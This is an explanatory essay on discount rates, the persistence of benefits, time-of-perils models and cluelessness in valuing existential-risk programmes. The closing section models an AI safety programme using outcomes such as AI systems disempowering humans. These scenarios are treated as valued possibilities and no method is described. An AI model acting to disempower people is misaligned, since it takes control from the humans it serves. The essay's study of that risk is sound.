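Two of the evaluators gave different advice on whether GiveWell should raise its overall discount rate from 4% to 4.3%. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) favours 4.3% but notes enormous uncertainty about the inputs. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) accepts either rate because the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 percentage points. It also criticises the review for going into too much detail to justify a rather imprecise exercise.

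GiveWell seems to have kept the same overall discount rate. It still used 4% in its estimate for cash grants when it updated that page in October 2025, and there is no announcement of a new rate in the September 2026 version of its guide to its cost-effectiveness analyses.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

A donor who can't decide between two discount rates should work out how much of the benefit would remain at each rate and average the results. Averaging the rates themselves discounts distant benefits much too steeply.

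Suppose the annual discount rate is equally likely to be 1.4% or 0.1%, and the benefit is 500 years away. The benefit keeps 0.09% of its value at the higher rate and 61% at the lower one, which averages to 30%. A single rate of 0.24% would have the same effect. Discounting at the average of the two rates, 0.75%, would leave only 2.4%.

| Years until the benefit | Average value kept | Single rate with the same effect | Value kept at 0.75% |
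|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 0.71% | 86% |
| 100 | 58% | 0.55% | 47% |
| 500 | 30% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.17% | 0.06% |

The single rate falls toward 0.1%, the lower of the two, as the horizon lengthens. If the true rate is 1.4%, the benefit almost certainly won't last 500 years, so nearly all of the expected value comes from the case where the rate is 0.1%. The possibility of the higher rate then reduces the expected value by about half, and a longer horizon barely increases that loss. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about interest rates in 1998 and concluded that the distant future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate.

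Even a small chance of a low discount rate raises the value of a distant benefit. If the donor is 99% sure that the rate is 1.4% and gives a 1% chance to a rate of 0.1%, the benefit 500 years away keeps 0.7% of its value, about seven times as much as it would at the average rate. SoGive made a small allowance for this uncertainty by taking 0.1 percentage points off the total rate it recommended for GiveWell.

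Christian Gollier pointed out a problem with Weitzman's argument in 2004. Weitzman compared a distant benefit with money today by discounting the benefit back to the present at the interest rate. One can instead let today's money grow at interest until the benefit arrives. The two methods agree when the rate is certain but give different answers when it is uncertain. If a dollar is equally likely to earn 1.4% or 0.1% for 500 years, it grows on average to about $549, the same as at a steady 1.26%. With this second method, the effective rate rises over time toward the highest possible rate instead of falling toward the lowest, as it does with Weitzman's.

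Most economists who have written on the puzzle think that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they disagree about why and under what conditions. The puzzle doesn't affect a discount rate that represents the yearly chance that the benefit is cancelled. The benefit's overall chance of surviving is the average of its chances under each possible rate, weighted by how likely each rate is, and calculating it doesn't involve money earning interest.

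The weak point of an uncertainty discount is its assumption that the rate is unknown but constant. If the rate were instead drawn anew each year, with even odds of 1.4% and 0.1%, the benefit would shrink at about the average rate, 0.75% a year. The real case is probably in between. Political stability varies from decade to decade, but some of the uncertainty is about lasting facts, such as whether technology will make societies more fragile or more secure.

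The choice between averaging outcomes and averaging rates makes little difference for the example programme if its benefit is only 20 years away. Averaging the outcomes gives a cost of $1,440 per life, and averaging the rates gives $1,450.

### How quickly forecasts get worse

Another way to judge the discount is by how well people predict events at different distances in time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined toward chance about five years out. He later wrote that, apart from lucky hits, forecasters can predict only the obvious in politics or economics ten years ahead. Tarsney thinks this may be too pessimistic, because accuracy in Tetlock's own data stayed significantly above chance even as it declined.

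Other evidence shows that forecasts are less accurate over longer time horizons. Tarsney cites Makridakis and Hibon's 1979 comparisons of forecasting methods, and unpublished data from Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses.

That last result is hard to interpret. In a 2019 review of research on forecasts of ten years or more, Luke Muehlhauser warned that many of the forecasts are vague, give no probabilities, and are hard to rate for difficulty. A low success rate may therefore reflect bold predictions rather than ignorance. Better evidence will arrive slowly, because nobody can score a tournament question about 2100 until then.

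Chaos theory also gives a reason to expect that we can predict only so far ahead. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow until they make the forecast useless. If the errors double every year, measuring the present twice as accurately extends the forecast by only one year. Tarsney points out that if societies behave like this, better data may never be enough to predict the distant future. But he mentions the founders of family fortunes as a possible exception, since they may have predicted, better than chance, how their investments would affect heirs many generations later.

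We can't turn this evidence directly into a discount rate, because a programme doesn't depend on everything that forecasters get wrong. Nobody knows which party will govern a country in 20 years, but an air filter will remove pathogens whichever party is in power. A programme that relies on one minister's support is much more exposed to political change than one that installs equipment.

If a forecast is no better than chance, the donor should ignore it and use the prior, rather than assume the benefit is zero. If the governments' decision on the safeguard is so far off that the donor's own analysis is worthless, the donor should use the 4% success rate of past campaigns. The example programme then saves a life for about $7,800, which is worse than the alternative but still has some benefit.

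### Counting a danger twice

An uncertainty discount can easily count a risk that the estimate already includes. GiveWell's 1.4% discount includes catastrophes, because a catastrophe would stop a child from earning more as an adult. But the estimate for a programme meant to prevent extinction may already allow for them. The example programme cuts the total chance of extinction this century by 1 in 100,000, so that figure excludes cases where it prevents one extinction event but another follows before the century ends. A donor who also discounts for extinction subtracts those cases twice.

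At Open Philanthropy's rate of 0.225%, this mistake would remove about 4% of the value of a benefit 20 years away, and 15% of one 74 years away. The error could be larger with SoGive's rate of 2.3%, which is based entirely on the risk of various catastrophes. A donor should exclude extinction risks from the discount rate and keep smaller disasters, such as a war that leaves most people alive but destroys the laboratories that maintain the safeguard.

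The same problem arises with the conditions behind the 10% chance of working. One condition is that governments would not otherwise have adopted the safeguard or something as good. If the donor was thinking about the next 20 years when giving this a 50% chance, the estimate already covers the possibility that a rival product makes the safeguard unnecessary, so the discount rate should not include it again. The rate should include that possibility if the donor was thinking only about the present.

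Another mistake is to discount the whole future because of doubts about one intervention. A new technology that made the safeguard obsolete would cancel the benefit of this programme, but it would not make the people alive at the time matter less. Other programmes could still protect them, and a donor could pay for a replacement. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, about 1,100 people living 500 years from now would count for as much as one person today. That rate may be a fair discount for the effect of one safeguard over such a long time, but it doesn't measure how much those people matter or how much good the rest of the cause could do for them.

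Even for the safeguard itself, the discount should stop once the benefit has arrived. If the safeguard prevents human extinction in 2046 and becomes obsolete in 2050, the people it saved are still alive. The value they and their descendants add to the programme after that depends on how long humanity survives, and no longer on the chance that the safeguard would fail.

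## How long the benefit lasts and what the far future adds

Preventing human extinction would benefit everyone who would live afterwards as well as the 8 billion people alive now. With a 10% chance of working, the example programme reduces extinction risk by an expected 1 in a million. If survival this century led to 10^16 more lives, the figure Bostrom uses, the programme would save an expected 10 billion lives at a tenth of a cent each.

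That sum assumes that humanity stays safe once it survives this century. How much the future adds depends on persistence, which is how long a difference made now lasts. If the safeguard prevents an extinction, its effect ends only when a later catastrophe kills everyone anyway, or when a new civilisation would have replaced humanity had it gone extinct.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first buys 10,000 healthy years of life through public health programmes. He gets this figure from GiveWell's 2021 estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, and from his own assumption that each life saved means 30 more healthy years. The second raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14, his deliberately low estimate. He counts only what this second option adds after those thousand years.

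From then on, two kinds of event can cancel the grant's effect. A catastrophe can destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to preserve. Or a new civilisation can appear where humanity would have died out, because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere, so that somebody would have been there either way. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), as with an uncertainty discount. The grant's expected value is then

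p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt,

where

- p is the change in the chance of survival, 2 × 10^-14
- v_e is the value of civilisation on Earth, 6 billion healthy years of life per year
- v_s is the value of each settled star, 300 million healthy years per year
- s is the speed at which humanity spreads, a tenth of the speed of light
- n(st) is the number of stars within the distance st that humanity has covered by year t.

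The integral runs from the end of the thousand years until the last stars burn out, in about 10^14 years.

In the other version of the model, humanity never leaves the solar system. The term for stars disappears, and Tarsney ends the integral after 500 million years, when the Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. Unless r is tiny, the integral of e^(−rt) is simply 1/r, so the grant is worth

(2 × 10^-14) × (6 × 10^9) ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r healthy years.

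This exceeds the 10,000 healthy years that the health grant buys only if r is below 1.2 × 10^-8, or about one nullifying event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers that extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone be higher. Even if nothing ever cancelled the difference, 500 million years would add only 60,000 healthy years, six times as many as the health grant.

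Settling space changes the result because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. At the density of the Milky Way, the number within reach after t years, n(st), is about 9.2 × 10^-8 × t³, and the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. The stars therefore add about 3.3 × 10^-12 ÷ r⁴ healthy years, which exceeds 10,000 if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. Cutting r to a tenth multiplies the stars' contribution by 10,000, until humanity has filled the Milky Way and stars become scarcer.

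The table gives Tarsney's results as multiples of the health grant's value.

| Nullifying events per year | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

Tarsney thinks the true rate is below 1 in 100 a year but can't narrow it down much further. At 1 in 100,000 a year, nearly all of the value arrives within about the first million years, far less than the billions of years in the longest estimates.

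These thresholds also depend on the low figure for p. With Todd's estimate of 10^-7 per $1 million, the grant would be the better option at any rate below 6% a year, even if humanity stayed on Earth. That threshold is far above any rate Tarsney considers plausible. The example programme would match Todd's estimate if it had a 10% chance of working, but it reduces risk only for this century, and humanity would also have to survive the following nine centuries.

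Since nobody knows r, a donor should average the grant's value over the possible rates. Low rates dominate that average, as they did with discount rates, but much more strongly. Tarsney suggests it would be overconfident to put the chance that humanity settles space below 1 in 1,000. He suggests the same minimum for the chance that r is one in a million or lower if humanity does settle space. Multiplying these minimums gives a one in a million chance that both are true. One-millionth of 47 million is 47, so this unlikely case alone makes the long-term grant 47 times as valuable as the health grant. The conclusion then relies on very small probabilities of enormous gains, and some people think a donor may ignore such probabilities.

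### If the risk stays high

Tarsney's calculation starts a thousand years from now, but many people who work on existential risk are most worried about present risk. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, which is 16 times the higher of Tarsney's two thresholds. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show what follows if the risk stays at 20% per century.

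In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. An intervention removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does not change the risk in later centuries.

1. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on. The later centuries are therefore worth v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ...] to people who reach them, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r.
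2. Surviving this century secures its own value as well, so survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r in total.
3. The intervention raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
4. Its value is therefore (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, the intervention removes more of it, but the future humanity can expect if it survives the century is shorter by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would add only one century in expectation, however many people the universe could support.

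The example programme cuts the risk by a fixed absolute amount, so its value depends on how high the risk is. An absolute cut of f is worth f × v/r. The table uses the assumptions that the programme has a 10% chance of working and that there are 8 billion lives in each century.

| Who counts, and the risk in every century | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8,000 | $1,250 |
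| Everyone, 20% risk | 40,000 | $250 |
| Everyone, 1% risk | 800,000 | $12.50 |
| Everyone, 0.1% risk | 8 million | $1.25 |
| Everyone, 1 in a million risk | 8 billion | 0.1 cents |

At a constant risk of 20%, counting future generations makes the programme five times as valuable. It also lowers the programme's break-even chance against the $5,000 alternative from 2.5% to 0.5%, if we ignore whatever the alternative does for future generations. This fivefold increase is far smaller than the factor of over a million in the naive calculation. If the programme is important because humanity is in great danger, then the future is also probably short.

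Later centuries may be better or more populous than this one, which would raise the limit. *High risk, low reward*, the later journal version of Thorstad's paper, calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, its square, or its cube.

| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
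| Steady | 0.5 | 50 |
| Square of time | 4.5 | 50,000 |
| Cube of time | 60.5 | 75 million |

Growth produces astronomical values only when the risk is low. Making the protection permanent doesn't add much value. Without growth, cutting the risk per century from 20% to 18% in every century from now on is worth only five-ninths of the value of this century.

### Whether the danger will pass

The limit disappears if the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now because humanity has recently acquired very destructive technology, but it will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

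Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, q. The safe period is worth v(1 − q)/q to people who reach its start. To get there, humanity has to survive this century and N − 1 more dangerous ones, so removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The first part is always less than one century. The second part can be very large if the later risk, q, is small, but it shrinks by a fifth with every extra century at 20% risk. If q is 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries when the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 when it lasts ten, and 0.1 when it lasts fifty. In the two-century case, the example programme, with a 10% chance of working, saves about 6.4 million lives at $1.56 each. In the fifty-century case, it saves hardly more than the 40,000 it would save if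 the danger never passed.

The hypothesis must therefore be that risk will fall by a large amount and soon. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting this and finds none strong enough.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but said little about how this would happen or how much safer it would make us. Thorstad considers greater international unity as an example. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so if they began to act for all of humanity, each would be protecting less than seven times as many people as it does now. This would give them a stronger reason to reduce risk, but not thousands of times stronger.

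The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner expected growing wealth to reduce existential risk. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a rational society would spend more and more on safety. In his economic model, the risk rises for a while and then falls toward zero. But the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas people who expect a catastrophe mostly blame new technology, including some meant for safety, such as a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth that could also deflect them toward it. The model's main result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but every country would rather let others pay.

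Settling other planets would help protect us from asteroids, since one asteroid can't hit two planets, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord estimates this century's existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000, out of a total of 1 in 6. Colonies on Mars would do little to stop a hostile AI or a pathogen that travellers could carry, and it would take many millennia to settle stars far enough apart to slow these dangers down.

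*High risk, low reward* explicitly sets AI aside, which leaves a large gap in the arguments. Some people expect advanced AI to end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage the remaining risks. Whether or not that would be desirable, the danger of building a technology for the first time may well shrink once people have built it safely.

A donor who doubts the hypothesis can still value the programme much more than one who rules it out. Suppose a donor gives a 99% chance to a permanent risk of 20% per century and a 1% chance to a risk that falls to 0.1% after two centuries. The programme then saves about 104,000 lives on average, more than twice as many as if the donor were certain that the risk is permanent. Such certainty would be hard to defend, because if humanity lasted another 10,000 years, almost anyone would conclude that the risk had been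 lower than 20%. At 20% per century, the chance of lasting that long is only about 1 in 5 billion.

The danger may also return. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, modelled 20 combinations of risk and growth, including a world with two dangerous periods separated by a safe one. Adding the second dangerous period reduced the value of lowering risk now by only about a quarter. The choice of growth path mattered far more. Assuming the danger passes, the same intervention was about 11 million times as valuable with cubic growth as with no growth.

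These models work in years, so they can also show how much the benefit depends on how long the protection lasts. In one example, extinction risk is 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to about 20%, and then 0.01% a year until the world ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 29 years of civilisation at its present value. Halving it for 50 years would be worth about ten times as much. Muñoz Morán doubts that many interventions could reduce risk a lot for more than 50 years.

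### Correcting published estimates

In his paper on three mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion biosecurity investment. They assumed that if humanity avoided biological extinction, it would survive for a million years with a population of 10 billion. But the investment doesn't reduce the risk from AI or nuclear war, either of which could end humanity sooner. Thorstad also thinks it more realistic to assume that today's spending cuts biological risk by 1% this century than to assume that it does so in every later century too.

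The table shows the lowest cost per life-year under each of their three methods for estimating the risk, assuming a total risk from all causes of 20% per century.

| Source of the biological risk estimate | Published | Allowing for other risks | Also counting only this century's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of experts | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| Laboratory accidents | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

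Together, the two corrections make the investment about 2,000 times as expensive per life-year. The original calculation assumed that 10,000 centuries were at stake, but if the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this one secures only about five in expectation. Global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100, which is now less than the investment's cost under every method. If the total risk is instead 1% per century, the investment costs at most $50 per life-year using the survey's figures, but still at least $1,800 using the other methods.

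Thorstad's remaining correction is to the number of future people. The largest estimates assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has, whereas most demographers expect the population to peak this century and then shrink. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If 30 billion are born, the example programme, with a 10% chance of working, would save about 38,000 lives in expectation even if humanity faced no other threats, so an end to the time of perils wouldn't raise that figure.

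A similar correction applies to Tarsney's model. If settlers need a thousand years to build up each colony before moving on to the next star, about five light years away, humanity spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%. The long-term grant then has the higher expected value only if the rate of nullifying events is below 0.0000145 a year, about a tenth of the original threshold.

These corrections are convincing criticisms of the published numbers, each of which describes a single optimistic scenario, but they reduce an average over many scenarios much less. If a donor gives a 99% chance to the projection of 30 billion births and a 1% chance to a stable population of 8 billion that lasts a million years, the programme still saves an expected 840,000 lives or so, nearly all of them from the 1% scenario. Demographers can't reliably predict birth rates centuries ahead, so 1% doesn't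 seem too high, but nobody has evidence to distinguish it from 0.1%. Thorstad also suggests that if the best-known estimates overlooked three factors this important, they have probably overlooked others.

### Whether the effect fades to nothing

A more radical objection is that preventing extinction now barely changes the chance of a vast future. The measured effects of other interventions tend to disappear within decades or centuries. A sceptic might therefore expect that preventing extinction this year would most likely lead to a world that is only slightly better, such as one where extinction comes next year. Suppose the possible futures are worth 0, 9, 99, up to some astronomical number. Moving a 1% probability from the future worth 0 to the one worth 9 adds 0.09 to the expected value, however much the best future is worth.

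The usual reply is that extinction is different, because humanity can reach a distant year only by surviving every year before it. The chance of reaching that year is therefore the product of the chances of surviving each year along the way. Reducing this year's risk raises the first of these chances. The product stays the same only if the later chances fall by exactly enough to compensate, and there is usually no reason why they should. Similarly, one turn of Russian roulette takes a second but reduces the player's remaining life expectancy by a sixth. We should still expect today's actions to leave unchanged the risk humanity would face in a distant year once it had reached that year.

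Tarsney's model helps explain why preventing extinction is unusual. An action makes a lasting difference only if both the state it brings about and the state it avoids would have lasted. Legal reforms often don't meet this condition, because a later government can repeal a good law or would have passed it anyway. Extinction would last, since an extinct humanity can't recover. Whether humanity's survival would last depends on how dangerous later centuries are, so Thorstad's result matters here too.

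The sceptic is right about interventions that only postpone a disaster. If the safeguard stops a group from releasing a pathogen, the group may look for a way around it and try again. Suppose half of the extinctions that the programme prevents would happen in the following century instead. At a constant risk of 20%, the programme would save 24,000 lives instead of 40,000. If all of them would happen in the following century, it would save only the 8,000 people counted at the start. A donor should ask what happens to the threat afterwards, but has no reason to assume that the effect always fades.

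### If nobody knows whether the future will be good

All of these calculations assume that future lives are good on the whole. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, argues that we may know nothing about whether the distant future will contain more good than bad, because forecasts stop being reliable long before then and humanity's course depends on discoveries that nobody can make in advance. If we have no reason to favour either side, good and bad futures of equal size are equally likely and cancel out. The far future's expected value is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth only what it does for people alive now.

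This brings the cost of the biosecurity investment back to about $156,000 per life saved at the survey's 2% risk, or $3,100 per life-year if each person saved gains 50 years.

Complete ignorance is a strong claim, though. Poor forecasts show that we can't predict the details of the future, but people generally try to make their lives better, which is some reason to expect more good than bad. But according to the preprint, this may not hold for animals or digital minds, who could greatly outnumber humans. That is a serious doubt, but it is also a specific prediction about who will exist and how they will fare, which someone in complete ignorance couldn't make.

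If we are only partly ignorant about whether the future will be good, a chance slightly above 50% can matter a lot. According to the preprint, a 50.1% chance of a good future is enough for the biosecurity investment to beat GiveWell's charities on four of its six cost estimates. That figure looks too low. If good and bad futures are equally large, a 50.1% chance leaves a net 0.2% of the future's value, which multiplies every published cost by 500. Only the estimate of 12.5 cents then stays below $100. Keeping four estimates below $100 would require a chance of about 66%.

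If the future is more likely to be bad than good, the total can be negative. At a constant risk of 20% and a 10% chance of working, the example programme saves 8,000 people now alive and 32,000 future people. Its total value reaches zero if the chance that the future is good falls to 37.5%, assuming again that a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good. A donor who relies on a larger future has to be more confident that it will be good. If the time of perils ends after two centuries, about 6.4 million future lives are at stake, and even a 49.9% chance of a good future would make the total negative.

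Work to improve the future, rather than to ensure there is one, avoids this problem. If a civilisation will exist either way, as it might after a transition to advanced AI, improving it is still worthwhile. But Tarsney suspects that reforms to institutions and values are easier to undo than extinction, so their effects may not last as long.

### What is left for people alive now

None of these results reduces the 8,000 lives that the programme saves among people now living, because later catastrophes, falling populations and fading effects all come after that benefit. *High risk, low reward* accepts that its arguments do little to challenge any intervention that is worth funding for the sake of the living alone. Only doubt about whether the future will be good can make the programme's total value negative. Even then, the programme benefits people alive today, and the donor has to decide whether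 a probably bad future outweighs that.

If a donor is nearly certain that existential risk will stay high or that the population will decline, the expected value of reducing the risk falls from astronomical to ordinary. If the donor knows nothing about the future's value, the far future adds nothing. How much the future adds matters most for the example programme when its chance of working is between 0.5% and 2.5%. At 1%, the programme costs $12,500 per life if only living people count, which is worse than the alternative, but $2,500 if future people also count and the risk stays at 20% per century. Above 2.5%, it is the better choice even if only living people count, so the donor doesn't need a view about the far future.

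## When no single probability can be defended

In every calculation so far, the donor could put a number on the programme's chance of working. Some philosophers think the evidence doesn't support any such number, because actions have too many consequences that nobody can foresee or weigh. If they are right, the programme's expected value is undetermined, rather than small or zero, and the donor can't say whether funding the programme is better than spending the money elsewhere, or even better than doing nothing.

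### Unknown effects that cancel and unknown effects that don't

The philosopher James Lenman raised this problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his argument. An act that affects who is born has vast consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts do this, and many trivial acts help to bring them about. The consequences people can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, meaning that we have no justified view on which of two acts has the better total consequences.

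*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with a story about Johann Kühberger, a director of music at Passau cathedral. Kühberger reportedly told his successor that he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees that the unforeseen effects of an act are large and don't actually cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each have an even chance of adding or subtracting one unit of value, their total will be about 80 units away from zero on average. But a decision has to rely on expected value. Helping an old lady across the road could lead, through a chain of chance meetings, to the birth of a murderous dictator. So could not helping her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. The two possibilities cancel in expectation, so the decision depends on the foreseeable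 benefit. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an online reply to Lenman, also holds that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose all you know is that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The chance of red is 50% if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 10% if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical statistics relies on some version of it, and the old lady is a clear case for applying it because every story about helping her has an equally plausible counterpart about not helping.

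Other cases lack this symmetry, such as Greaves's example of buying malaria nets. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might strain the environment or, as Mogensen notes, produce more inventions. We have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of buying nets are much better than those of not buying them, some reason to think they are much worse, and no obvious way to weigh these reasons against each other. Without symmetry, we can't assume that the reasons cancel. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and considers it a real problem, unlike the simple kind. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is more troubling than she believes.

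Work on existential risk produces complex cluelessness. The reasons to expect the example programme to help, such as laboratory tests of the safeguard, are quite different from the reasons to expect it to backfire, such as attackers learning from its research.

### A range of probabilities

Greaves tentatively suggests describing this state of mind with imprecise probabilities, a set of probability assignments in place of a single one. She leaves open the possibility that a rational person should settle on a single probability assignment.

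Suppose the donor thinks the evidence is compatible with any net chance of helping from −2% to 10%. The example programme's expected effect then ranges from 1,600 lives lost to 8,000 saved, while the alternative saves 2,000. Mogensen defends a rule called maximality, under which one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability the evidence allows. The table applies this rule to several ranges.

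| Admissible net chances | Expected lives saved | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 10% | 2,400 to 8,000 | better | better |
| 1% to 10% | 800 to 8,000 | better | incomparable |
| −2% to 10% | −1,600 to 8,000 | incomparable | incomparable |
| −2% to 2% | −1,600 to 1,600 | incomparable | worse |

Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If the programme and the alternative were equally good, saving 100 extra lives would make the programme better. With a range of −2% to 10%, the extra lives only move the programme's value to between −1,500 and 8,100, so neither option is better.

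The rule can still rank options whose ranges overlap. If a precaution would raise the programme's net chance by one percentage point whatever the right figure is, the range becomes −1% to 11%. The programme is then better with the precaution, because its net chance is higher at every admissible probability.

The midpoint of the range from −2% to 10% is 4%, at which the programme saves 3,200 lives and beats the alternative. Defenders of imprecision reject this midpoint because it gives the two ends equal weight, and the donor adopted a range only because the evidence supplied no weights. In the earlier case, by contrast, the donor could average the two possible chances of backfiring, 2% and 12%, because they were equally likely.

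The midpoint also depends on how the donor measures the range. If the chance of working lies between 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary midpoint is 5.05%, which gives 4,040 lives. On a scale of ratios, the midpoint is 1%, which is ten times 0.1% and a tenth of 10%, and this gives 800 lives. The programme is better than the alternative only at the first midpoint. The ends of the range are also vague. If the lowest admissible net chance were −6% instead of −2%, the midpoint would fall to 2% and the alternative would be better.

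The unanimity rule is also sensitive to the ends of the range. If the admissible net chances run from 3% to 10%, the programme is better than the alternative. Adding a single probability of 2.4% makes the two incomparable, even if the programme is much better on every other admissible probability. A donor who follows the rule therefore needs good grounds for deciding which probabilities to admit, and Mogensen acknowledges that no accepted theory provides them.

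### Malaria nets and children's wishes

Mogensen argues that, under this rule, a donor who cares only about the total good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, though most people find the choice easy. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saved a young child's life for about $4,500.

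His reason is that almost all of the expected difference between the two charities lies in the distant future. If 10^16 people could still live, as Bostrom supposes, changing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion changes the expected number of future lives by 10,000. That is five times the number that $10 million spent on nets saves directly. Fewer deaths from malaria might change extinction risk by one in a trillion, through population, technology or the environment, and nobody knows in which direction. Some admissible probabilities may therefore favour Make-A-Wish.

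Mogensen doubts that donors can avoid the difficulty by funding work aimed directly at reducing extinction risk, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims and none is on the way. Donors have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where anyone can check them. He doesn't expect the unanimity rule to require an impartial donor to fund this work, though he says the question needs more study.

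He acknowledges that he can't prove a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out, and he relies largely on the intuition that they should be. He also doesn't insist on the unanimity rule. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he doesn't know of a convincing decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

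DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, bases a stronger conclusion on unawareness, meaning that people have never thought of some possible consequences and picture the others only in outline. "AI takes over", for instance, covers both a future in which humans get nothing and one in which they keep 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises.

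1. The normative premise is that a preference for one act over another on impartial grounds needs a particular kind of support. We must have reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to weigh all the possible consequences, would give that act the higher expected value. A sense that the act is good isn't enough.
2. The conceptual premise is that if our picture of the consequences is vague enough, we have no grounds for expecting such a reasoner to favour either act, or to find them equal.
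3. The empirical premise is that our picture of the total consequences of any act is that vague.

If all three are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

Most of DiGiovanni's argument supports the empirical premise. Suppose a donor has thought of five ways the example programme could help and three ways it could do harm. The effects the donor hasn't thought of need not split in the same ratio. People who want to act may think of benefits more easily, while cautious people may think mostly of harms. What people think of also depends on their reading, friends and interests. Nobody knows how likely people are to discover each kind of effect, so the donor can't correct for these influences.

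Dividing the future into finer categories does not solve the problem either. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, too many to assess one by one, and each category still includes both good and bad futures.

### A case study from AI safety

DiGiovanni models an AI safety research programme to show how unawareness can make it indeterminate whether a programme's value is positive or negative. DiGiovanni divides possible futures by who permanently shapes them, then assigns ranges to the programme's effect on each outcome's probability and to each outcome's value.

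| Outcome | Change in its probability, in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems disempower humans, then settle space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans settle space | whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The programme's value is the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that outcome. In one case it lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 2 points and raises that of a benevolent human future by 1 point, a malevolent one by 0.1 and anything else by 0.9. If the four outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, in the order of the table but with the changes matched to their own outcomes, the total is

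(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

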